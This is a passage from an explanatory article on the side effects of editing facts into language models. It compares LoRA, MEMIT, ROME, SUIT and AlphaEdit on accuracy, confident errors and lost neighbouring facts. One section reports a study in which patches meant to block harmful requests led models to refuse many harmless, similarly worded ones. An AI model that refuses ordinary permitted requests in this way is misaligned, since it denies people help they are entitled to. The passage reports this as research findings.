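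To check whether this did harm, Anand ranked the model's choices by confidence and calculated the error rate among the most confident ones, for every cutoff. The average of these rates is low if the model makes its mistakes when it is least sure. Suppose it makes four choices and gets one wrong. If the wrong choice is the least confident, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 25%, and the average is 6%. If it is the most confident, the rates are 100%, 50%, 33% and 25%, and the average is 52%, though accuracy is 75% in both cases. The average rose by 10.7 percentage points after the LoRA edits and 10.2 after MEMIT. Random changes of matching size raised it by 0.5 points.

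With real document retrieval, accuracy fell from 59% to 47% after LoRA and 45% after MEMIT. In this stress test, every search returned a correct page, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one, so ordinary users would probably see a smaller drop. The LoRA model's perplexity also tripled. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning, so the damage is not limited to methods that locate a fact and edit it. A second model showed a similar effect, but its size varied threefold with the order of the edits.

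In three of Anand's five combinations of model and method, the MMLU score fell to about the level of random guessing, although the edited facts still passed their tests.

### Damage to harmless neighbors

Corrections to behavior can also have side effects that general tests miss. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) studied patches that stop a model from answering particular harmful requests. These patches shift the numbers the model computes as it runs, without changing its weights, so the results are only indirect evidence about knowledge editing.

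For each harmful request, the researchers wrote ten harmless ones with similar wording or structure. Before patching, four models answered 97% to 99% of the harmless requests. One patch reduced this to 71% in Llama 3.1 8B, though the model's MMLU score fell by only 0.07 points. In Gemma 3 4B, the same patch reduced it to 77% and lowered the MMLU score by half a point. The worst patch left Gemma answering only 28%. But with another patch, Qwen2.5-3B still answered 94%.

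### The case for editing

Defenders of editing can reasonably object that many of these failures come from early methods, small models or unusually heavy use. Even with ROME, a single edit does not always do much general damage. Holmov and colleagues found that ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, but Llama 3.2 3B's only from 9.46 to 9.59.

Newer methods also hold up much better over many edits. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) removes from each key the part that many subjects share, such as the fact that "Chrome" is a proper noun. In the Space Needle example, this would mean not changing the neuron that responds to every Seattle landmark. SUIT also limits the change in value to two directions, which mainly raise the new answer's score and lower the old one's.

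After the editing method SUIT made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, 99.7% of the edits had succeeded, and the model still answered correctly on 74% of the neighboring facts it had known before. With another method, AlphaEdit, that share was 31%. When the edits were made one at a time, the share was 72% with SUIT and 17% with AlphaEdit. The model's average score on six general language tests fell only from 63.4 to 63.0 with SUIT, and over 5,000 edits it stayed much more stable than with AlphaEdit.

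This is real progress, though losing a quarter of neighboring facts would still be a serious fault in a product. On RippleEdits, SUIT did only about as well as earlier methods or somewhat better. Neither the mask study nor Anand's tests included SUIT, so it is unclear whether it overwrites old facts and whether it preserves a model's judgment of documents.

Results for the same method can also differ sharply between studies. In Anand's tests, 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit lowered Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score to chance level. Park and colleagues made the same number of edits to that model with AlphaEdit, and its general score fell only from 28.9 to 28.1. The two studies used different general tests, and Anand estimated C from a smaller sample of text than the published settings specify. A developer therefore can't rely on a method's published results and has to test the edited model, including on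 facts and documents the edits were not supposed to affect.
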